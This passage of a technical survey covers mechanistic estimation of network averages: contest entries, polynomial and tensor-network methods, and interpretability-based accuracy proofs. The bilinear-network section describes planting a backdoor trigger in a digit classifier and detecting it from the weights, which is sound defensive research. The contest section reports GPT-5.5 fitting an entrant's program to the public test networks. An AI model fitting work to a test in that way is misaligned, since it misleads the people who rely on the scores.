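Several of the strongest entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so an estimator can average over the length of the input exactly and only has to approximate the average over directions. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of directions spread very evenly over the sphere. The full set has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction, for a total of 66,048. Any two directions from different groups meet at nearly a right angle.

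The entrant kaileh57 published a computer-checked proof that this set is almost the best possible of its size. In the limit of wide networks, no other fixed set of that size with positive weights on its directions can lower the proof's error measure by more than about 0.02 per cent. Large further gains therefore have to come from giving some directions negative weights or from using the particular network's own weights.

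Many entrants used the network's weights to save compute. A quick calculation or a small pilot run identifies neurons that almost never fire and neurons that almost always do. The program can delete the former, treat the latter as linear, and use its compute on the rest.

A control variate uses the weights to correct the estimate from sampling. If the sampled activations in a middle layer average slightly too high, the final averages will probably be off in a related way. A program that has the true averages for the middle layer can estimate the effect on the output and subtract it. Team Puffi took this approach in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. It used a propagation method similar to ARC's to get the averages at layer 9, before errors had built up much, and a fitted linear map to carry the correction to layer 32.

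Reversing the order worked less well. The entry in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) sampled through 31 layers and calculated the last one from formulas. It scored 498, only a little better than plain sampling.

| Phase 1 method | Public score (billionths) |
|---|---|
| Rescaled covariance propagation (pscamillo) | 2,450 |
| Learned propagation (Pepper) | 1,950 |
| Rebuilt fourth-order cumulants (Cipo) | 1,650 |
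| Calibrated propagation | 997 |
| Plain sampling | 647 |
| Fixed directions (skye_nygaard) | 155 |
| Fixed directions with a control variate (Team Puffi) | 91 |
| Public leader, method unpublished | 18 |

The leader's squared error is about a fifth of what the fixed directions achieve, so the method probably uses the individual network in a way nobody has described. Two entries with even lower scores disappeared from the leaderboard in a final rescore.

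By ARC's standard, the fixed directions are still sampling, even though they are not random. Mechanistic estimation also contributed little to Team Puffi's result. The control variate lowered the error by 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7.8 to 26.3) and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Most of the gain over plain sampling came from better inputs and arithmetic that took less compute.

If a hybrid wins the Phase 1 prize, it will show that knowing the weights reduces the compute that sampling needs. This would not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a mechanistic method exists, ignoring constant factors. But it would be modest evidence that such methods are hard to find for networks this deep. We would learn little about safety, since a hybrid used on a trained network would still have sampling's weakness wherever it relied on tested inputs.

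### What limited the formulas

To see how much a propagation method could improve, some entrants replaced part of its calculation with the true values. The entrant trim_qewas found that exact means and covariances at every layer would lower the score to 55, and that adding each neuron's exact third and fourth cumulants would lower it to about 8. The surviving leader on the public board scored 18, so a propagation method could lead if it calculated these quantities accurately within the budget. jamesrahenry concluded that propagation methods could not compete in Phase 1, partly because even a score of 8 was behind the leader at the time, an entry that later disappeared.

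Improving one part of the calculation often made the answer worse. An earlier edition of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer without shrinking or growing, so they accumulate over all 32 layers. Errors in different layers also partly cancel. When trim_qewas put the true variances into a tuned method, its error rose 8.5 times, because the other parts had been adjusted to offset errors in the estimated variances.

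Attempts to adapt the estimate to each network also commonly failed. The 129 groups of directions each give their own estimate, and the standard method averages them equally. In one entrant's tests, choosing the weights for this average using the true answer removed about 80 per cent of the error, even on outputs not used to choose them, but choosing them using only information available to a contest program removed about 1 per cent.

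### Phase 2 and wider networks

AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now the same as in 4-layer networks of width 256, where ARC's algorithm clearly beat sampling.

The most detailed public account, 504aldo's *Everything we tried*, suggests that the change had the intended effect. It describes a K = 3 method that runs no inputs through the network. The method scored 5.4 billionths, compared with 393 billionths for the covariance propagation program supplied with the contest and about 1,200 billionths for plain sampling. Its squared error was 56 times lower than sampling's, and it used a quarter of the compute.

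ARC's factorized algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size. 504aldo rearranged it, compressed the contributions from early layers, and replaced most of the compute-heavy fourth-order cumulants with a multiple of the covariances. This last step uses one number per layer and halved the error, but 504aldo fitted those numbers on eight public networks and does not know why the rule works. Adding sampling did not help, because it needed to reduce the variance by a factor of at least 33 and 504aldo achieved at most 1.5.

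This entry ranked about tenth on 10 September 2026, when the leader, marius_binner, had a score of about 2.7. The top teams have not published their methods, so whether they sample is unknown. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and according to one entrant's forum post, the winners will be announced on 15 November.

### The work of language models

Language models did a large part of this research. ARC encouraged their use and gave it as one of the reasons for holding the contest. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. Pepper lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Another entrant submitted an 82-page report and said he had not edited a line of code himself.

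A second model's audit showed one entrant that GPT-5.5 had fitted its program to the public test networks. Heavy use of similar models also makes agreement between teams less informative. At least four teams built the full set of 66,048 directions, but the 82-page report suggests that language models steered entrants towards the same ideas. ARC was unsure whether it could draw general lessons from strong entries written mainly by language models.

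## Polynomial approximation and tensor network contraction

Cumulant propagation follows a network's activations from layer to layer. ARC has also tried replacing the whole function with a polynomial, because the average of a polynomial over Gaussian inputs has an exact formula. This worked for several problems with random data. ARC then tried it on a network with one trained layer, where the formula becomes an infinite sum over linked arrays of numbers. How the arrays are linked determines whether such a sum is quick or impractically slow to compute.

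### Tensors and contractions

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices; a vector has one and a matrix has two. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) uses a notation from physics that draws each tensor as a shape with one leg for each index. If each index can take d values, a tensor with N legs holds dᴺ numbers. With twenty legs and ten values for each index, that is 10²⁰ numbers, far too many to store.

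Contracting two legs means setting their indices equal and summing over all the values. In a drawing, the two legs are joined. Joining the legs of two vectors gives their dot product, and joining one leg of a matrix to a vector gives the matrix-vector product. Joining a matrix's two legs to each other gives its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. A tensor network is a set of tensors with some of their legs joined. Any legs left free are the indices of the result, so a network with no free legs is a single number.

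### The average of a polynomial

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let f(x) = xᵀAx with A = [[1, 1], [1, 0]]. Then f(x) = Σᵢⱼ A_ij x_i x_j = x₁² + 2x₁x₂. The average of x_i x_j is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Averaging f therefore joins the two legs of A, which gives the trace of A, 1.

Computing the variance requires the average of f², which contains two copies of A and a product of four Gaussians. By Isserlis' theorem, that average is again a sum over pairings, and the three pairings of the four Gaussians each join the legs of the copies differently. One joins each copy to itself and gives tr(A)² = 1. The other two join the copies into a ring, and each gives tr(A²) = 3. The average of f² is therefore 7, and subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 2·tr(A²) = 6.

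Three copies of A have six legs and 15 pairings. One pairing gives tr(A)³ = 1, six each give tr(A)·tr(A²) = 3, and eight each give tr(A³) = 4, so the average of f³ is 1 + 18 + 32 = 51. To get the third cumulant, the partition formula subtracts the products of lower cumulants, 1³ = 1 and 3 × 1 × 6 = 18. These are the contributions from pairings that don't link all three copies. The remaining 32 comes from the eight pairings that link all three in a ring.

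The k-th cumulant of any polynomial is likewise the sum over all the networks that link k copies into one piece. For a quadratic function these networks are always rings, and the k-th cumulant is 2ᵏ⁻¹(k − 1)!·tr(Aᵏ). Polynomials of higher degree have more legs per copy, which allows many more networks. The legs of three copies of a degree-4 polynomial can be paired in 10,395 ways.

Writing the polynomial in Hermite form removes the pairings that join a copy to itself. In this form, f is 1 + (x₁² − 1) + 2x₁x₂. Every term after the constant averages to zero, so the mean is the constant term.

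### Intersections of random halfspaces

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center used polynomials to estimate the probability that a random point x in n dimensions lies in all of k random halfspaces. Each halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, defined by v_t·x ≥ 0 for one of the random directions v₁, …, v_k. The probability that x lies in all k halfspaces is also the probability that all k neurons of a random one-layer ReLU network are active at once.

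The probability averages 1/2ᵏ over all choices of directions, but the estimator has to find the value for the particular directions it receives. For two directions, the exact value is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. No such simple formula exists for large k.

ARC's method handles the conditions one at a time. Let h_t(x) be 1 if x satisfies condition t and 0 otherwise, so that the target is the average of h₁h₂⋯h_k. The algorithm starts with h₁ and replaces it with its best polynomial approximation of degree d or lower. It then multiplies this polynomial by h₂, approximates again, and continues through all k conditions. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial. This is a deduction-projection estimator, with a polynomial in place of the Gaussian.

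With two directions and d = 1, the best linear approximation to h₁ is 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π), where v₁ has length 1. Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π). The exact answer has arcsin(ρ) in place of ρ, so the estimate keeps only the first term of the arcsine series. In 256 dimensions, ρ is typically about 1/16 in magnitude. The linear estimate then differs from the default of 1/4 by about 0.01 and from the exact answer by about 0.0000065.

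The projection step never changes the current average, because constants are among the polynomials it keeps. The only error comes from ignoring how the discarded part would have interacted with later conditions. Those conditions point in random directions, so they are unlikely to line up with any particular discarded pattern. There are on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ independent patterns of degree d + 1, and each accounts on average for about 1/nᵈ⁺¹ of what the later conditions contain. ARC chooses the largest d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε², which makes this share smaller than ε², the allowed squared error. In 256 dimensions, the algorithm uses degree 1 to match the accuracy of a few thousand samples, degree 2 from 65,536 samples, and degree 3 from about 17 million.

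Finding the best polynomial quickly was the difficult part. A polynomial of degree 2 in 256 variables has 33,153 coefficients. Fitting them by ordinary linear regression takes at least a billion operations per condition, while checking 65,536 sampled points takes about 17 million. Ordinary powers also overlap: x₁² averages 1, so it partly duplicates the constant term, and changing one coefficient alters the best value of another. Hermite polynomials don't overlap under a Gaussian, so projecting onto degree d means deleting the higher terms. With this basis, ARC reduced the running time to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling. In 256 dimensions, leaving out constants, sampling is faster only beyond about four billion samples.

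The solution depends on how the directions are drawn. ARC believes it can also handle Gaussian directions that favour one axis, but it has no method for an arbitrary covariance matrix or for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Random formulas and permanents

A later ARC update, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extends the method to other averages of the form

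E[F(c₁, x)F(c₂, x)⋯F(c_k, x)],

where the c's are random data that the estimator receives and x is the variable to average over. Three problems fit this form:

| Problem | x | Value of each factor | What the average gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | A random point | 1 if x is on the correct side | The chance that x is on the correct side every time |
| 3-SAT | Random true or false values for n variables | 1 if the clause is true | The share of assignments that satisfy the formula |
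| Permanent of an n × n matrix | A random assignment of columns to rows | The entry where a row meets its assigned column | The permanent divided by n! |

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true. Each clause is true for 7/8 of assignments, so if k clauses were independent, the fraction of assignments satisfying all of them would be (7/8)ᵏ. Clauses that share variables are not independent, so the estimator has to calculate how much this changes the fraction for the given formula.

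In every case the algorithm has to choose which information about the partial product to keep, a problem ARC calls mechanistic L² sketching. The remaining factors are unknown in advance, but their distribution is known, so the algorithm keeps the patterns those factors are most likely to pick up and drops the rest. For halfspaces, the patterns to keep are the low-degree polynomials. Finding the patterns is feasible only when the problem has enough symmetry, such as having no special direction. Michael Winer's alternative method for 3-SAT relaxes this requirement a little by allowing the coefficients of each factor to have any size, as long as their signs are random.

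The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that its methods match or beat sampling for halfspaces and 3-SAT, apart from logarithmic factors. The methods have been less successful on permanents. In 2025 ARC listed the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s among the problems it had solved, but in a later update it called this case trivial. The permanent of such an n × n matrix is a sum of n! terms, each +1 or −1, and any two terms are uncorrelated. Guessing zero for the average term therefore gives a mean squared error of 1/n!, which for a 20 × 20 matrix is what sampling would achieve with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ draws. Matrices of 0s and 1s are a real test because their terms are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and ARC's method still does much worse than sampling on them.

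### A network with a trained second layer

Everything in these problems is random, so the estimator needs no advice. The Alignment Research Center compares its results for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which has to deal with training, to be much harder. Its first serious attempt at trained weights, in 2025, used a network with n₀ inputs and one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons:

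output = ψ(f(x)), where f(x) = Σ vᵢφ(wᵢ·x).

The first-layer weights wᵢ stay random and gradient descent trains only the vᵢ. ARC set two goals. First, given suitable advice about v, the estimator should match sampling for every choice of v, on average over the random wᵢ. Second, an explaining algorithm should produce that advice from a full record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

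The average of f is easy to calculate one neuron at a time. But the output activation ψ is nonlinear, so the average output depends on the whole distribution of f, and the estimator needs the higher cumulants of f.

Cumulant propagation is unreliable for this network because training can change v so that the high-order cumulants the method drops are no longer small. For example, with enough hidden neurons and a suitable activation function, f can approximate the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. This product has a variance of 1 and a third cumulant of 0, but its fourth cumulant is 3⁴ − 3 = 78, so stopping at the third order would drop a cumulant larger than any of those kept.

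ARC therefore approximates f with a high-degree polynomial in the inputs, written in Hermite form. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor with d legs and n₀ᵈ entries, which ARC named after the Hebrew letter shin. Each cumulant of f is a sum of contractions, as in the quadratic example, but coefficient tensors of every degree replace the copies of A, which makes the sum infinite.

The estimator receives the coefficient tensors as advice. The matching sampling principle allows the advice to be roughly as long as v, which here means n₁ numbers. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, that is enough for the degree-3 tensor. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), every tensor the estimator needs fits if 1/ε² is smaller than n₁. ARC also believes that an explaining algorithm could learn the tensors alongside gradient descent, but it has not published a proof.

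The infinite sum was only partly solved. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to add up the important terms by brute force. If the layer is merely large, the estimator needs faster ways to contract networks and a way to identify those that contribute too little to matter. One test uses the operator norm, the largest factor by which a tensor, treated as a matrix, can stretch a vector. A network can contribute substantially only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, so the estimator can abandon a contraction as soon as it produces a tensor with a small one.

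ARC warned that even a complete solution might run more slowly than sampling, because the algorithm would be so complicated. A complete solution would also not cover deeper networks or any training of the first layer. ARC does not appear to have published one since. When ARC announced its results for random MLPs in May 2026, a reader suggested tensor networks as a test case for weights that are not random. ARC replied that its researchers had been thinking about mechanistic estimation of tensor network contractions as a problem in its own right.

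### Why contraction can be slow

The legs of a tensor network can be contracted in any order without changing the answer, but the order can greatly affect the running time. Suppose A and B are matrices with 1,000 rows and columns and v is a vector. Computing ABv takes about a billion multiplications if you multiply A by B first, but two million if you multiply B by v first.

Taylor gives an example with a larger gap, a ladder of N tensors with N/2 on each side. Contracting all of one side first produces a tensor with N/2 legs, which has 10²⁰ entries when N is 40 and each leg has size ten. Contracting the ladder rung by rung never produces a tensor with more than three legs, or 1,000 entries, and the total time grows in proportion to N. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network, but simple rules of thumb often work well.

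For some networks, contraction is slow even in the best order. For example, we can write any 3-SAT formula as a tensor network. Each clause becomes a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with a 1 for each of the seven combinations of values that make it true and a 0 for the one that makes it false. Tensors that copy a variable's value link the clauses that share it. Contracting the network then counts the satisfying assignments. A fast exact method for all tensor networks would therefore quickly count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, which is a #P-hard problem.

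Exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the network's treewidth, a measure of how far its shape is from a tree. A ladder has a small treewidth however long it is, while a square grid's treewidth grows with its side length. These results concern exact answers for the worst networks, whereas ARC needs only an approximation as good as sampling and can use advice.

### Approximate contraction

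Physicists have long needed approximate contractions, since tensor networks also describe magnets and quantum systems. A common method is belief propagation, in which each tensor repeatedly sends each neighbour a summary of what it has received from the others. This gives the exact answer on a tree, in time proportional to the number of links. It is approximate on a network with loops, because it treats a tensor's neighbours as independent even when a loop connects them. Mean propagation through Boolean circuits is inexact for the same reason.

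Sim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Loop Corrections to Belief Propagation for Tensor Network Contraction*, corrected this error for the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which neighbouring variables, each +1 or −1, tend to agree. When there is no outside magnetic field, the exact total is the belief propagation answer multiplied by

Σ u^|G|.

The sum runs over every set G of links in which each variable has an even number of links. Here |G| is the number of links in G, and u measures how strongly neighbours agree. A ring of four variables has two such sets, the empty one and the whole ring, so the correction is 1 + u⁴. This is 1.06 when u is 0.5 and 1.66 when u is 0.9.

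The number of sets of links grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Some earlier methods use formulas to sum the most important loops, but the resulting series can diverge when correlations are strong, which is when the correction matters most. Others treat a small cluster around each tensor exactly, and their error shrinks exponentially as the clusters grow, though slowly when correlations are long-range. Sim and colleagues instead sampled sets of links at random, favouring those that contribute most. On small grids their results matched the exact answers to within sampling error, and on larger ones they were much more accurate than belief propagation alone.

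Belief propagation and the loop formulas derive their answers from the structure of the tensor network, as a mechanistic estimate should. The random correction instead estimates the size of the whole sum from randomly drawn sets. It also requires every term to be positive so that the terms can serve as probabilities, but the tensors of a neural network have entries of both signs, and their contributions can largely cancel.

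Sketching shortens the tensors instead. A count sketch shrinks a long vector to m numbers by giving each entry a random sign and adding it to one of m randomly chosen totals. If two vectors x and y are sketched with the same random choices, the dot product of their sketches equals x·y on average, with a variance of at most 2|x|²|y|²/m. *Approximating Tensor Network Contraction with Sketches* (Heddes, Givargis and colleagues, 2026) gives the first version of this method that works for networks with loops. For a relative error of ε and a network with t contractions, the sketch size has to grow as 3ᵗ/ε², where 3ᵗ is about 3.5 billion for 20 contractions. For networks without loops, the paper reduces this to t/ε².

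These guarantees bound the error relative to the size of the input tensors, not the size of the answer, which is a serious limitation when cancellation makes the answer small. For example, two random unit vectors with a million entries have a dot product of about 0.001. A sketch of m numbers has an error of about 1/√m, so it needs about a million numbers to detect the dot product, as many as each vector has entries. Heddes and colleagues show that no sketch could guarantee an error relative to the answer without giving up most of the compression.

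A count sketch fails ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method because its accuracy depends on random draws, even though it never runs a neural network on sampled inputs. ARC's own L² sketching chooses what to keep without randomness, using the distribution of the remaining factors to determine which parts of the function will matter.

### Networks built from multiplication

Some interpretability researchers avoid polynomial approximation by changing the network. A bilinear layer replaces the activation function with a multiplication. It applies two weight matrices L and R to the same input, multiplies the results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix D:

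D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)).

Every output is then exactly a quadratic polynomial in the input, and a tensor with three legs describes the whole layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found that such layers perform competitively with standard ones.

The polynomial f from earlier is one of these layers. Since x₁² + 2x₁x₂ = x₁(x₁ + 2x₂), we can take L = (1, 0), R = (1, 2) and D = 1. These weights give the matrix [[1, 2], [0, 0]], which differs from A. But the function depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix (its average with its mirror image across the diagonal), and that symmetric part is A. Comparing two networks weight by weight can therefore make identical functions look different.

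Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, defined a measure called tensor similarity that allows for this. If the tensors 𝒜 and ℬ describe two networks, then

sim(𝒜, ℬ) = ⟨𝒜, ℬ⟩ / √(⟨𝒜, 𝒜⟩⟨ℬ, ℬ⟩).

This is the usual formula for the cosine of an angle, but the inner product is the average of the product of the two networks' outputs over Gaussian inputs. The similarity computed from the weights therefore measures how similarly the networks behave on those inputs. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B, the inner product is 2·tr(AB) + tr(A)·tr(B). Comparing f with g(x) = x₁² gives an inner product of 3, while f with itself gives 7 and g with itself gives 3. The similarity is 3/√21, or about 0.65, calculated without sampling any inputs.

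They tested the measure on trained networks. In one experiment, a network with a single bilinear layer learned to read house numbers from street photographs. They then trained it further with a backdoor, stamping a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the images and labelling those images as 9. The backdoor worked on 96 per cent of stamped images, while accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent. To measure how clearly each method detected the change, they took the average similarity between saved versions of the network from the same side of the change, and subtracted the average similarity between versions from opposite sides:

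| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images, though it did only modestly better than comparing the weights directly. It also needs a version of the network from before the attack, and it shows that the function changed but not what the new behaviour is. Looking only at the digit 9 gives a clearer signal, but a defender would first have to suspect that digit.

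Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also followed networks through ordinary training. In a network that learned addition modulo 113, accuracy on unseen sums jumped from chance to perfect, and tensor similarity showed that the function was still reorganizing after the jump. When they removed the digit 9 from the training images of a house-number network, the part of the tensor for that digit returned to roughly the state it was in before the network had learned the digit. They also trained a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters, in which products of linear functions replaced the usual attention mechanism. Tensor similarity divided the model's training into distinct stages, while other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

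All these networks are trained, which is unusual for results calculated from weights alone. However, the method works only for networks built from multiplications, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes most leading models. The measure also averages over Gaussian noise, so the difference it finds between two networks could come mainly from inputs that nobody would give them.

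Deep networks pose a further problem because a stack of bilinear layers has a tensor too large to write out. The researchers therefore calculate inner products one layer at a time, with a few matrix multiplications for each. This method doesn't detect when two networks compute the same function in different ways. For example, one network might compute x₁²x₂² by squaring both inputs and multiplying the squares, while another multiplies the inputs and squares the product. The layer-by-layer formula gives these two networks a similarity of 0. The researchers' proof that identical functions always score 1 relies on rearranging all the inputs at once, which is too slow for deep networks.

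Average outputs are also hard to compute for deep bilinear networks. For one layer, the average is a trace, which is easy to compute. But each extra layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so five layers multiply together 32 linear functions of the input, and the average of that product is a sum over about 2 × 10¹⁷ pairings. Bilinear layers remove the error of approximating an activation function with a polynomial, but an estimator still needs a fast way to compute this sum.

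## Interpretability as a source of proofs and estimates

Training puts structure into a network's weights, and an estimator has to use that structure to do well on trained networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this structure by using the weights and activations to work out which steps a network carries out. Some have turned such findings into proofs and estimates of a network's accuracy. This has worked only for very small networks, but it has exposed gaps in findings that had seemed complete.

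### Explanations for people and for algorithms

Most interpretability researchers want an account of a network that people can read, and they accept that it will be partial. The Alignment Research Center wants a complete account that an algorithm can use, even if it is as large as the network and no easier to read.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for explanations that people can understand. They connect understanding with compression, because someone who understands a series of observations can reproduce it from a shorter description. But they count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand, which a zip archive does not obviously do. They also require a faithful explanation to follow the network's own intermediate steps, not just match its outputs. They argue that the whole field depends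 on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. ARC's programme does not need this conjecture, because only an algorithm has to use the explanation.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of small trained networks, proposes that an explanation of a network amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss, and that the explanation is as good as the estimate. For a network that has to pick one of ten positions, someone who has not looked at the weights can estimate an accuracy of 10 per cent, which is a mechanistic estimate but a very poor one. A better explanation should come closer to the true accuracy for the same compute.

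With this test, researchers can compare two explanations without asking whether anyone finds them convincing. But it leaves out much of what people want from an explanation. An estimate of a network's accuracy can be correct without showing which steps the network takes, where it goes wrong or how to repair it. Partial understanding also counts for little under this test, even when researchers have learned enough from a network to build a better one by hand, as happened with some of the networks in AlgZoo.

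### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

ARC also funded work on a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it can support a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had no MLP layers and a single attention layer, which controls how much information the model takes from each position in its input. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

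A proof here is a computation on the weights, together with a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) gives the exact accuracy, while proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. A compact proof falls between these extremes, and is useful if it gives a good bound in far fewer operations than checking every input.

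The trained networks all solve the task in much the same way. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies what it attends to into the output. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are 39, the 40 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 per cent of the attention. If the other three are 38, it gets about 80 per cent.

The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. To show that a network is right on the sequence 5, 12, 40, 20, it is enough to check sequences that have 40 as the largest number, 20 at the end, and either 5s or 12s in the remaining places, but never both. Each check involves at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Calculating shared quantities once and ignoring the order of the numbers saves more work. This "cubic"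 proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and the average bound is still 95.3 per cent.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers, by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately. This can be wasteful. Suppose we need the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. The sum is always 10, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0, because each minimum uses a different y. The remedy is to average g over z for each value of y, and move that average into the first term before minimizing. Both values of y then give 10, and nothing is left over in the second term. Using this trick doubled the bound for the shorter proofs:

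| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues also counted the free parameters that each proof leaves to be filled in by observation. The proof that checks every input leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs about 8,000 or fewer. Shorter proofs therefore seem to require more understanding of the network. Understanding also affected how tight the bounds were. Proofs that assume attention depends only on the size of a number tended to give tighter bounds for networks where this was closer to true.

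### Noise without structure

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small parts of the computation that fit no known pattern. These parts hardly affect the output in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine unless someone can rule it out.

If 10,000 errors of size 0.001 all have the same sign, they add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. Without further information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10, which is about a hundred times too large when the signs are random.

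The same problem arose with the matrix that determines attention in the transformers, which is a product of several others. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole product with a simpler matrix with only a small error. But when they simplified each factor separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying the matrices together first avoids the problem, but requires the computation that the proof was meant to save. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic arguments.

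### Modular addition and permutations

The networks that find the largest of four numbers have no MLP layers, which are usually harder to explain than attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP layer in transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but could confirm what happens in between only by trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

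Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. The network represents the inputs a and b as waves with a few frequencies k, and for each possible answer c the layer approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on numerical integration.

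The curve can't rise or fall faster than a known rate, which limits the error of every rectangle. This gives a bound for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of neurons. In the main network, the proven bound on the error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. Ignoring the integral altogether would give an error of 100 per cent, so any bound below that is an improvement. The bound is loose because the errors from overlaps and gaps between rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues know no quick way to calculate by how much.

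Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle a disagreement between two teams about how networks combine two permutations. The teams had published different explanations, and both fitted some of the evidence. Five objects have 120 permutations, which makes 14,400 pairs to combine.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In an idealized version of the network, changing either input changes the output in a matching way, so one forward pass establishes its accuracy on all 14,400 input pairs. A verifier program then bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealized one. Verification took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

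They trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. For most of the rest, the bound was zero. Many of these failures were networks that differed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it describes. Among the 55 networks without such differences, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. Their best attempt to turn one of the two earlier explanations into a proof gave a bound of zero for every network.

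The usual way to test an explanation is to alter parts of the network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The earlier team did this and got encouraging results. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the test on a network that the explanation could not possibly fit, the results also favoured the explanation. Proofs are therefore a more demanding test, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one may only mean that the proof was inefficient.

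### Bounds for language models

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a more general method that starts from a crosscoder, an extra network trained to represent the activations in many layers at once as a combination of a few features from a shared list. People can often say what a feature stands for.

The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer. If a layer can multiply an error by up to K, the error after the layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the layer adds. If each layer adds 0.1 and K is 3, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

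Part of the added error arises because a neuron's response to two features together is not the sum of its responses to each. The researchers retrained the crosscoder to reduce this effect by making a single feature account for most of each neuron's input. The largest feature's share rose from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This lowers one term in the bound, but not nearly enough to make a proof for the whole model practical.

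Ladner and Althoff (2026) pursue a more modest goal in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask how far such a description can depart from the model when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Their main experiments used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and sparse autoencoders, which describe the activations in one layer. For each sentence, they computed a guaranteed upper limit on the error across these replacements, and searched for bad cases to get a lower limit. Both limits rose in later layers. Because the lower limit comes from actual cases, its rise shows that the descriptions do get worse there, and that the increase isn't only due to a pessimistic proof.

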